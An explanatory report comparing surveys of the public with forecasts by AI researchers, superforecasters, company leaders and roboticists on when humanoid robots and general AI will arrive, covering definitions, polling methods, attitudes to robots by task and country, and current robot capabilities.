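# When Humanoid Robots and General AI Will Arrive: Public Opinion and Expert Expectations Compared

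## What counts as a humanoid robot, as general AI, and as an expert?

A humanoid robot is a machine with a roughly human form. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most kinds of work. For about a decade, research groups and pollsters have asked AI researchers, experienced forecasters and ordinary people when such machines will arrive and whether they will do good. The public's answers differ from the specialists', but it is harder to tell how much the two groups disagree, because they have often answered different questions. The meanings of "humanoid", "general AI", "arrive" and "expert" all vary between surveys. There is also far more evidence on general AI than on humanoid robots.

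### Humanoid robots and four kinds of arrival

Engineers have trouble defining a humanoid robot, though most people would know one on sight. A draft of the International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2025) gives a strict definition, describing a humanoid as a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human, including by travelling on its lower limbs. A human-looking torso on a wheeled base would therefore seem not to qualify. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, has a looser definition. Its *Humanoid Robots* (2025) treats two legs as typical but not essential, and mainly requires that the machine can do tasks in human surroundings without anyone having to adapt the surroundings.

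Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, declined to define "humanoid". Their study group at the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, found that requiring any single feature, such as two legs or a head, makes the class too narrow to be useful, while accepting any human-like feature lets in nearly everything. The group would rather sort all robots by their structure, behaviour and use. That may suit a standards committee, but pollsters need a single term to ask about. A workable compromise is to call a robot humanoid if it has a torso, arms, usually a head, and either legs or a wheeled base, and if its makers intend it to work in places built for people.

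A person who asks when these robots will arrive may mean when they will be demonstrated, go on sale, work reliably without supervision, or be widely owned.

A demonstration proves that a robot can do something at least once, usually in a place its makers chose, but not that the robot did it alone. Under teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot's motion in real time, and viewers of a video may have no way of telling. ISO's draft vocabulary reserves the word "robot" for machines with some degree of autonomy and classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device", a distinction that few survey respondents will have encountered. Someone who watches a human-shaped machine fold one shirt may also well conclude that it can do the laundry. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that a robot's appearance leads people to expect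 a certain level of ability and intelligence from it.

A product on sale is easier to verify because it has a price and a buyer. Stanford University reported that average selling prices were as high as $200,000 in 2024, and IFR reported in 2025 that makers still produced humanoids only in small numbers. But a sale is weak evidence that a robot does useful work. A laboratory may buy a robot to experiment on it, and a company could sell a household robot that its own staff control during the harder chores.

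Reliable unsupervised work is probably what most people care about, but nobody can predict when it will arrive without specifying where the robot will work and how reliable it must be. A robot that performs 200 tasks a day and succeeds at 99 percent of them fails twice a day. That may be tolerable in a fenced factory cell but not next to a toddler, because current humanoids weigh 66 kilograms on average, by Prather and Keller's figures, and the two-legged ones can fall over. Stanford University ranks workplaces by how much dexterity and safety they require, from simple assembly and inspection up to eldercare and home service, and considers some humanoids ready for the easy end now. It adapted that ranking from Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids. The order of difficulty is still plausible, but the judgment of readiness deserves more caution.

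Widespread ownership of humanoid robots depends on price, repair, safety rules and taste as well as on ability, so a person can be hopeful that robots will be able to do the work but doubt that many people will own one. When the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) presented its position paper *Humanoid Robots*, it called humanoids well placed to automate complex tasks but acknowledged that mass adoption as household helpers may not come in the near or medium term.

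These events need not happen in a fixed order, and decades may separate them. Two respondents who expect the same future may therefore give different dates for the arrival of humanoid robots. One may say 2025, thinking of trials in factories, and the other may say 2045, thinking of robots in half of all kitchens.

### General AI, with and without a body

Definitions of general AI differ most plainly over whether they include physical work. The widest one in common use is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. For the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That includes physical tasks such as plumbing and surgery.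 They asked respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether they would be adopted, and to exclude tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

The same survey also asked about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two milestones are defined almost identically, yet respondents put full automation decades later. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one of the explanations they suggest is that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If that is right, some respondents who gave a date for HLMI had a system without a body in mind, regardless of the question's wording.

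The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) deliberately excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

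So LEAP's AGI could exist without a single useful humanoid robot, and a humanoid could be worth its cost moving boxes without anything like general AI. The definitions also differ on cost and availability. HLMI must be cheaper than human workers, while LEAP's AGI may cost considerably more than they do. LEAP's AGI must be on the market, while HLMI need only be feasible, so a system that a laboratory could build but has not sold might count as HLMI but not as LEAP's AGI. Forecast dates for the two are therefore not directly comparable.

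### A worked example: two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" AI system. Between 1,800 and 1,900 people have forecast on each. The table gives the median forecast date for both questions at two points in time.

| Reading taken | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
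| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The criteria do not support reading the gap between the two questions as the extra time that robots need, even though only the harder question includes a robotic task.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier question. Its earlier wording survives in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a title that promised rather more than "weakly general" does. A single unified system had to do four things:

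- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90 percent on a Winograd challenge, a set of sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
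- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person, according to the question, could easily manage all of these.

The harder question also has four criteria. One is robotic and requires the system to assemble a scale-model car, given suitable hardware and written instructions. The other three also differ from those in the easier question. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces the question's wording on another forecasting site, describes a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, in which participants may send images and audio files as well as text. The system must also answer expert questions across many fields and solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems. The human standard is what "at least some humans" can complete, rather than what a typical graduate finds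 easy.

A forecaster could therefore put the second date three years after the first because of the model car, the longer and more hostile Turing test, or both. The gap narrowed by two and a half years between the two readings, but this does not show that forecasters have become more hopeful about robots. Each date is also the median of its own set of forecasts, and the difference between two medians may not equal the median of the differences that individual forecasters would give. To isolate the effect of robotics, researchers would have to split a group of forecasters randomly in half and ask one half the question with the robotic clause and the other half the same question without it.

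### Experts, forecasters and the public

"Experts" can refer to people with very different knowledge. AI researchers know the methods and how fast they have recently improved. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and they note that these people are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Some may never have worked on a walking robot. Roboticists know about hands, batteries and falls. Economists know how slowly firms and households adopt technology that already works, which is more relevant to when people will own robots than to when robots will be demonstrated. Company leaders see unreleased products and budgets that outsiders don't, but predicting an early date helps them raise money. The market chapter of Prather and Keller's study contrasts the "fervent visions of founders" with a market that is "always seemingly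 five years in the future".

LEAP's expert group combines AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so its median blends several of these outlooks. The Forecasting Research Institute also puts the same questions to members of the US public and to superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments and not for any knowledge of AI. Those tournaments mostly used questions that resolved within a few years, so the superforecasters' record is weaker evidence of how accurate they will be about 2050.

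The public is everyone else, and the sampling method matters most for this group. In a probability sample, pollsters draw people at random from a known population, so they can estimate the error that chance introduces. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is roughly 3 percentage points. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for a panel or clicked on a poll. Pollsters can weight it to match the population's age, sex or region, but they cannot easily correct for an interest in robots that led people to take part, and a larger opt-in sample does not remove this bias.

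Expert surveys have a similar weakness. ESPAI at least starts from a definable population, authors at named venues, but its respondents are those who chose to reply. Anyone can take part in Metaculus, which scores forecasts to reward accuracy, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Its users are neither an expert sample, because they need no technical credentials, nor a random sample of the public, because they are self-selected.

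### Whether, when, and whether for the good

Most surveys summarize their answers with a median forecast, which has half the responses above it and half below. For a date, this is usually the year by which the middle respondent gives the event a 50 percent chance of happening. For ESPAI's headline years, Grace and colleagues instead collected three year-and-probability pairs from each person, fitted a smooth curve to them, averaged everyone's curves, and took the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. The two methods can give different years. Suppose three people give a 90, a 50 and a 40 percent chance of some event by 2035. The middle respondent's date is 2035, but the average chance by then is 60 percent, so the averaged curve reaches 50 percent earlier.

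A date also assumes that the event will happen, so a careful survey asks about that separately. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year they will agree, if they do. In spring 2026 the median expert answered 80 percent and 2050. A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 omits the condition attached to that year. A person who held both views would give AGI by 2050 a chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

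Whether general AI will be good is a separate question from when it will arrive. A respondent who expects it in 2030 may dread it. Survey questions about timing and benefit also sometimes refer to different things. LEAP's panelists gave dates for AGI, but the benefit they judged was AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, with or without AGI.

Polls of the public can go wrong by offering no way to answer "never". Suppose 30 people in 100 think humanoid robots will never be common in homes, and the other 70 name a year. The median is around the 35th-earliest date if the pollster drops the 30, but around the 50th if the pollster keeps them, which could be decades later.

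## What does the public expect of humanoid robots, and does it want them?

Few pollsters ask the public when humanoid robots will arrive. Most ask whether people would trust a robot, live with one or buy one, and those who mention time tend to fix the period in advance. In YouGov's *How much of an impact do you think robots will have* (2026), 5,574 adults in Great Britain judged how robots would affect manual jobs over the next ten years. A decade earlier, 60 percent of people in a British Science Association survey thought that robots and AI would lead to fewer jobs within ten years, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Neither result shows when people expect humanoid robots to arrive. Apart from the Forecasting Research Institute's public panel, which also makes forecasts about robotics, the only evidence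 on timing is a few surveys of uneven quality.

### When people expect robots

YouGov asked the most direct question in January 2025, just after companies had shown prototype household robots at CES, an electronics fair in Las Vegas. It asked 1,247 American adults when they thought household robots would become common. *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* reports that 7 percent expected this within two years, 15 percent in three to five years, 22 percent in six to ten years and 24 percent later than that. Ten percent said never, and the remaining 22 percent presumably did not know.

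The median respondent who named a date expected household robots to be common in about eight years, or late 2032, assuming answers were spread evenly within each band. Counting the "never" group as the latest answers makes the median only about a year later. The undecided are a bigger problem for this estimate, because only 44 percent of the whole sample named a date within ten years.

It is also unclear what these people were picturing, since a household robot need not be a humanoid. dpa-AFX's *Fast jeder Zweite will Roboter im Haushalt helfen lassen* (2026) reports that 33 percent of people in Germany already use a robot vacuum cleaner. Someone who counts those could reasonably say that household robots are common now.

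*People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a more recent survey, this one about humanoids, in which the median respondent thought they would be a "common sight" within ten years. That is close to the YouGov result, though a "common sight" is an easier standard than a common household possession, since a few robots on every shopping street would be enough. Koetsier, a technology journalist who writes for Forbes, calls it a Forbes survey. His summary omits who paid for it, how many people took part and exactly what they answered, so it adds only a little support.

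Hungarians seem less impressed. According to Trade Magazin's *Twenty-two out of a hundred Hungarians are afraid of humanoid robots*, three-quarters of them know of humanoid robots, but they do not think the technology will determine their lives within ten years. The two findings are compatible because people can expect to see humanoids often without expecting them to matter much.

The earliest date comes from a question about jobs. In July 2026 the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and YouGov found that Americans expect robots to start taking people's jobs within five years, but not their own. Semafor, a news site that had the results exclusively, gave no sample size, question wording or percentage for either half of that finding, so "Americans expect" could mean 51 percent of them or 80 percent. Job losses at a few warehouses would also be enough to count as robots starting to take jobs.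 Steve Weber, a Breakwater partner, told Semafor that despite anxiety about displacement, robotics still feels "a little bit distant" to people.

People who expect robots in the workplace soon do not necessarily expect to be affected themselves, and this was true of Americans long before the current humanoids existed. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Claims Journal (2017), nearly two-thirds of respondents thought that most retailers would be fully automated in 20 years, and more than half expected machines to replace most fast food workers, insurance claims processors and legal clerks within their lifetimes. Yet they were fairly optimistic about their own work. In October 2025, the Pittsburgh Robotics Network found that only 12 percent of people believed their own job was at risk, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Americans See Promise in Robotics*.

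### Which work people would give to a robot

People's willingness to accept robots depends heavily on the task. In the Breakwater survey, most Americans were comfortable with robots in grocery stockrooms and on loading docks, where customers would not see them, but only 39 percent were comfortable with them in a self-checkout area. Self-checkout is already automated, so automation alone is unlikely to explain the objections. People may dislike having a moving machine among the shoppers.

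The largest survey of this kind is Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026). Hexagon, a measurement technology company, paid the research firm Vitreous World to question 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in October and November 2025. Respondents said whether they would prefer a human or a robot for each of several workplace tasks. Among adults, 68 percent preferred a robot for lifting and moving heavy items, 54 percent for carrying and delivering, 52 percent for monitoring hazards and 50 percent for cleaning shared spaces. For looking after the sick, the elderly or children, 12 percent chose a robot and 71 percent a human. Children aged 8 to 18 were more open to robots in general but gave nearly the same answers on care, with 16 percent choosing a robot and 67 percent a human.

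The contrast was milder when Hexagon asked about places. Sixty-three percent of adults were comfortable with robots helping in factories and warehouses, 45 percent in hospitals and clinics, and 39 percent in classrooms. Far more people would accept a robot in a hospital than would choose one as a carer, perhaps because a robot can help in a hospital by doing jobs like moving linen.

None of these results are specifically about humanoids. The survey defined a robot as a machine that carries out tasks alone or with human guidance, and noted that robots "don't always look like people". Hexagon's chief technology officer nevertheless concluded from the results that people feel most comfortable "working alongside humanoids" in industry. Hexagon has an interest in that conclusion because it makes a humanoid called AEON. On appearance, 28 percent of the sample preferred machine-like robots, 22 percent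 preferred human-like ones, and half had neither preference.

In a Polish survey of 1,011 adults by UCE Research and the firm Brave Mind Fighters, 79.6 percent agreed that robots could do at least some tasks in shops, according to the newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Yet when respondents picked suitable tasks from a list, no task was chosen by more than a third of them. About 32 percent chose giving information on prices and products, and as many chose stocking shelves. Support fell to 16.8 percent for helping a customer choose a product, 13.5 percent for handling returns and 9.1 percent for deciding a complaint. People may have left a task unticked without opposing it, but support dropped as the work required more judgment.

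People are also less accepting of robots in riskier tasks. In a 2016 British survey, 70 percent wanted robots to monitor crops, but 53 percent would not trust them to perform surgery and 62 percent would not trust them to fly a commercial aircraft.

Opinion on care of the old is harder to measure because answers depend heavily on what "care" means. In a 2013 survey by Sciencewise, a British programme for public dialogue on science, 90 percent were uncomfortable with the idea of robots caring for children or elderly parents. Three years later, 49 percent of the British Science Association's respondents wanted robots to do domestic tasks for elderly or disabled people. The questions differ too much to tell whether this was progress, a possibility Robohub raised. Respondents can welcome a robot that cleans an old man's kitchen without wanting a machine to take over the rest of his care. Blay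 Whitby, a technology ethicist quoted by Hexagon, also says that framing matters, with most people saying no to care by a robot but yes to technology that helps them stay in their own home.

### A humanoid or a machine for each job

Someone who wants help from a robot may still not want it from a humanoid. University of Washington researchers Radka, Layne and Cakmak tested this in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, using two questionnaires on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used AI-generated pictures of older adults getting help with eight tasks. For each task, one picture showed a humanoid and another showed a special-purpose machine, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum cleaner.

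In Radka and colleagues' first study, 40 people compared the pictures side by side and said which robot they would prefer at home for the task. They could also answer that either was fine or neither was acceptable. The table shows how many people chose each answer.

| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
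| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Medication | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Overall preference | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

Overall, 45 percent of participants in the first study preferred a set of special-purpose robots and 37.5 percent preferred a single humanoid. The gap was wider in the second study, where 58.3 percent of 36 other participants made special-purpose robots their first choice and 36.5 percent chose the humanoid. Radka and colleagues conclude that most people prefer special-purpose robots, which slightly overstates their results. The first study found no majority, and even in a random sample of 36 people, the margin of error on 58.3 percent would be about 16 percentage points.

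The differences between tasks are more convincing, but participants may have been choosing proven products over speculative ones rather than choosing by shape. They clearly preferred special-purpose machines for stairs, getting around, medication and vacuuming, and such machines are already on sale for all four. The humanoid did better for dressing, cooking and laundry, where the alternative was a speculative robot arm. Eating fits this explanation less well. A feeding robot is already on sale, yet slightly more people chose the humanoid in the first study, though the second study reversed that result.

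In the second study, between 16.7 and 55.6 percent of participants called the humanoid unacceptable, depending on the task, though only 19.5 percent did so when judging it overall. A picture of a humanoid carrying someone on the stairs drew the strongest objections, including "I would absolutely not in a million years want this." Other participants found humanoids too bulky for simple chores or worried that a stranger might control one remotely. One compared the robot's blank black face to a security camera.

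These people were judging under favourable conditions, because the instructions told them to assume that every robot had been extensively tested and approved by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. Several gave this as their reason for trusting the robots. Most also did not yet need such help and were imagining that they did. At a 2025 workshop, the researchers asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would like a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks, and all six said no. Six people cannot represent everyone with a disability, but these six had used assistive robots at home, which most of the Prolific participants had not.

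### Living with one and paying for one

People in Germany are almost evenly divided on having a humanoid at home. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, surveyed 1,159 people aged 16 and over in the summer of 2026. Forty-eight percent could imagine using an AI-controlled humanoid in their household (18 percent "definitely" and 30 percent "rather yes"), while 47 percent rejected the idea. Fifty-three percent feared losing control over their own home, and 46 percent agreed that the more human a robot looks, the creepier they find it.

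Among the 48 percent of German respondents who were interested, 87 percent would let the robot tidy up, 73 percent would let it clean, and 55 percent could imagine it looking after someone in need of care. This last group makes up about 26 percent of the whole sample, so the survey does not show majority support for robot carers.

American figures vary much more. In 2025 three surveys put interest in home robots at three very different levels:

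- 65 percent were interested in owning an advanced home robot, in a survey of more than 1,000 consumers by the consultancy Altman Solon, which Consulting.us' *Consumers interested in home robots, but not willing to pay up yet* (2025) reported;
- 38 percent were interested in having a robot to help with household tasks, in YouGov's January poll;
- 11 percent said they were likely to buy a robot assistant like Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, in Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely* (2025), while 73 percent said they were unlikely to.

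Opinion probably did not change this much within a year. People can be interested in owning a robot without thinking about its price, whereas the word "buy" brings the price to mind. In Altman Solon's *Humanoid home robotics survey*, nearly 70 percent of respondents would not pay more than $5,000, and 25 percent would not buy at any price. Figure AI's target price for its Figure 03 humanoid is $20,000, so this reluctance could also limit sales. Verasight mentioned Optimus too, so some people's opinion of Tesla or its chief executive may have affected their answers. One Washington participant said Elon Musk's politics had counted against the robot.

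Koetsier's figure of 78 percent "detractors" is the most negative of all, but its meaning is uncertain. He describes detractors as people who see humanoids as more threatening than helpful. But in market research, a detractor is often anyone who rates their likelihood of recommending something at six or lower out of ten. If the Forbes survey used that scale, the 78 percent would include many people who are only lukewarm.

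### Who answered, and who paid

Few surveys about robots use random samples, and most that do are old. Pew and Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, both recruit respondents at random, but their robot results above date from 2017 or earlier. YouGov surveys a panel of volunteers and weights their answers to match the population. dpa-AFX calls the Bitkom survey "representative" without explaining how Bitkom selected its respondents, and pollsters use that word for both random samples and weighted volunteer panels. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Roboter im Haushalt* reports the same survey, so the two news stories about divided Germans are not independent evidence.

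Several of the other surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Their figures may still be accurate, and some are unfavorable to the sponsor's business. United Robotics, a robot company, surveyed nearly 8,000 people in the United States, France, Canada, Italy and Germany, and Euronews Next reported in 2024 that about 60 percent were uncomfortable with human-looking androids. But a sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicize. Comparisons within one company survey, such as Hexagon's between lifting and caregiving, are therefore safer to use than a single percentage from it.

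The Washington questionnaires are more transparent, since Radka and colleagues published their pictures, questions and methods. But the participants were still paid volunteers, and there were only 76 of them, so the study is better evidence of why people like or dislike a humanoid than of how many people in a country do.

Reader polls cannot support any estimate of public opinion, because they measure only the readers who vote. In September 2026, Live Science asked its readers whether they would let a humanoid do their chores. Hughes-Castleberry's *'Maybe robots can maintain houseplants'* reported that more than 600 had voted by the middle of the month, with 42 percent in favour and 36 percent against. Maule's *Have your say*, which invited the votes, first told readers that a hidden person sometimes steers these robots and that one model costs about $20,000. The main negative option was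 "No, I don't trust it with my dishes (or data)", which poorly fits someone who trusts the robot but cannot afford it.

### Whether opinion is changing

The share of Europeans with a generally positive view of robots fell from 70 percent in 2012 to 64 percent in late 2014, according to Eurobarometer surveys. Eurobarometer interviews roughly 1,000 people in each member state, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But two surveys are too few to establish a long-term decline, and both predate the current humanoids.

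Later surveys rarely repeat the same question. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources. One tracks how worried working Americans are that their jobs will be automated, and the other tracks whether Americans think robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Neither covers whether people want a robot at home. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. People may be similarly pessimistic about humanoids, but these figures don't show whether they are.

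Polls of young adults allow a rough comparison over time. In 2016, 55 percent of Britons aged 18 to 24 could see robots as domestic servants in their household. In January 2025, 52 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 were interested in a household robot. The countries, age groups and questions all differ, but these results show no sign that enthusiasm has surged along with investment.

Some companies expect acceptance to grow as people meet more robots. Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports that 52 percent of British adults worry that something might go wrong when they interact or work with robots, compared with 29 percent in South Korea. In China, 75 percent of adults have encountered a robot in real life, and 63 percent would be comfortable with one at home. In Britain, where exposure is lowest, only 32 percent would be. Koetsier reports that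 88 percent of people who had met a humanoid described the experience as positive, and that their intention to buy one was three times as high as among people who had not.

Familiarity may well make people more accepting of robots, but these comparisons cannot prove it. Countries differ in much more than how many robots people see, and people who already like robots are more likely to seek one out. The Washington panel is a small counterexample, since its members knew assistive robots well and still did not want humanoids. To find out whether contact changes minds, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after a robot arrived in their shop or workplace, and compare them with people in places that did not get one.

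## When do technical experts expect useful humanoid robots?

Specialists expect useful humanoid robots anywhere from 2027 to well beyond 2035. People who sell robots give most of the early dates, usually for a breakthrough in software. Roboticists and market analysts tend to give later dates, for robots that can do household work. Almost all of these people were speaking for themselves, at conferences or in notes to clients, so their answers are hard to compare with the American public's guess that household robots will be common by about 2032.

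### What humanoids do now

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint reported in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that makers produced only about 16,000 in all of 2025.

Other counts are much higher. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, describe a Chinese industry report that puts shipments for China alone at more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply about 22,000 worldwide for the same period. The two bodies may define "humanoid" differently, but neither news report explains the gap. AgiBot, the largest maker, says it shipped 9,700 robots in that half-year and held 43.1 percent of the market,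 which implies a world total of about 22,500. This doesn't independently confirm Counterpoint's total, because the market share itself comes from Counterpoint, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

Most of the recent growth has come from robots that greet, guide or entertain people. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026. Unitree, the second-largest maker, sells mainly to laboratories, schools and developers, and UBTECH has a new line for reception desks and exhibitions. In a project that looks more like ordinary work, Galbot and the delivery company Meituan have moved their robot pharmacies from a trial to daily operation. Counterpoint says humanoids in factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and it expects clearer growth there in the first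 half of 2027.

Shipments are therefore weak evidence of what the robots can do with their hands. In early 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a more informative review, *Where autonomy works*. It examines one task at a time and counts only what robots do without human control. The table gives its ratings for eight tasks, where "validated in lab" means that robots have shown most of the required abilities under controlled conditions with reasonable reliability.

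| Task | Most advanced robots | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm | In commercial use at close to human speed | Production deployment |
| Sorting packages | Figure's humanoid | 95 percent accuracy for an hour, about four times slower than a worker | Validated in lab |
| Folding laundry | Physical Intelligence's arms | 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, 75 percent on harder items such as jeans | Validated in lab |
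| Tidying a bedroom | Physical Intelligence's robot | Every part of the job, though often not at the first try | Validated in lab |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Figure's humanoid and Physical Intelligence's arms | Parts of the job only | Significant limits in lab |
| Taking out the trash | Tesla's Optimus and a one-armed wheeled robot | Parts of the job only | Significant limits in lab |
| Cooking simple meals | Several, mostly arms | Single skills, such as grilling meat | Early research stage |
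| Assembling IKEA furniture | A robot at UC Berkeley | Positions planks while a person drives the screws | Early research stage |

The table makes humanoids look more capable than they are, because Epoch AI rated whichever robot did best, whatever its shape. It found that the humanoid form is rarely the best suited to industrial jobs. A possible exception is at CATL, a Chinese battery maker, which says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. If true, this would be impressive, because flexible cables twist and sag.

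Some robots still rely on remote human operators for tasks they cannot do alone. Epoch AI judged that Neo, 1X's $20,000 household humanoid, did not appear to be working autonomously in a video of it watering plants. Loki Robotics, which runs wheeled cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, acknowledged that people had to take control in many unusual situations. *Are humanoid robots creepy?* (Cone and McLoughlin, 2025) mentions a high-profile prototype that still needed a remote operator. The shipment counts do not separate autonomous robots from remotely operated ones.

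A result from later in 2026 goes beyond Epoch AI's review. Stanford University's Movement Lab connected a Unitree robot to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and had it clean up an unfamiliar kitchen. According to the lab, the robot needed no training data from that room and could fetch an object it had seen earlier in response to a vague request. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026) gives no success rate or speed for the trial. The trial is good evidence that a general model can direct a robot through an unfamiliar kitchen, but much weaker evidence that the robot could do so reliably every day.

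### The dates, and who gives them

The LEAP panel should provide the best comparison on robots. The Forecasting Research Institute says a recent wave of the panel covered robotics, but its summary of the April and May 2026 wave includes none of those forecasts. Without the panel's median forecasts, any comparison has to rely on predictions from named individuals and firms.

AI researchers as a group have given only indirect evidence about when useful humanoids will arrive. The late dates for full automation of labor in ESPAI may partly reflect doubts about automating physical work, but respondents were judging every occupation at once, and a humanoid could be useful long before it could replace surgeons.

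Company leaders give the earliest dates. At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla would "probably" be selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027, as TechCentral's *From care homes to production lines, the robots are coming* reports. He was forecasting when the robots would go on sale, rather than when they would do useful work. Musk also has an unusually direct stake in humanoid sales, because his pay deal reportedly does not pay out in full until Tesla has sold a million of them, Cone and McLoughlin note.

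Wang Xingxing, the chief executive of Unitree, shortened his forecast within months. In August 2026 he said that a "ChatGPT moment" for robots, meaning a sudden leap in ability, could take a decade. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he said it could come in one or two years, perhaps with OpenAI's next model. His test is that robots should complete 80 percent of assigned tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar places, from spoken or typed commands alone. He allows more time for housework. Parkiet's *Kolejny rynek czeka na „moment ChatGPT”. Popłyną miliardy dolarów. Szansa dla Polski?* reports that he said humanoids will manage 80 percent of household tasks within ten years at most. Unitree sells the robots that a better model would control, so he benefits if buyers believe the software is nearly ready.

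Other Chinese executives disagree with one another about when the breakthrough will come. Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of Daxiao Robotics, told a panel in March 2026 that it could come in as little as two years. On the same panel, Shao Hao, chief expert at the robotics lab of the phone maker Vivo, thought it would take closer to a decade, according to CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?*. Wang He, Galbot's chief technology officer, expects it before the end of 2028. These forecasts may be influenced by the companies' businesses, since Daxiao and Galbot need customers for robots, while Vivo earns its money from phones.

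Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, plans to start selling its Atlas humanoid to outside customers in 2027. But Amanda McMaster, who oversees the company's finances, considers it harder to make the robots pay for themselves than to build them quickly. Her view carries some weight because a seller has good reason to play this problem down.

Roboticists who are not selling humanoids tend to be more doubtful. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, has written that today's humanoids will not learn to be truly dexterous, even though companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training them. 24 Chasa's *Учени* reports that speakers at the Humanoids Summit in California quoted him on this. Brooks has his reputation at stake because *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) added humanoids to the predictions he reviews in public. Elsewhere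 he argues that technologies such as domestic electricity and air travel took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the economy. If humanoids follow that pattern, their effect on work would come in the second half of the century, even if they sell well now.

*Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, puts the major breakthroughs in robot hardware about 15 years away and progress in how robots interact with people at half that time. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the bodies are nearly finished and only the software is missing.

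Analysts usually give separate dates for factories and homes. FNArena (2025) reports a forecast from Digitimes, a Taiwanese firm that researches technology supply chains. Digitimes expects humanoids to work mainly in manufacturing for the next three to five years, doing repetitive tasks on flat floors and at first away from people. It expects them to spread to services in five to ten years and to take on general housework only after ten, which is after 2035 counting from December 2025.

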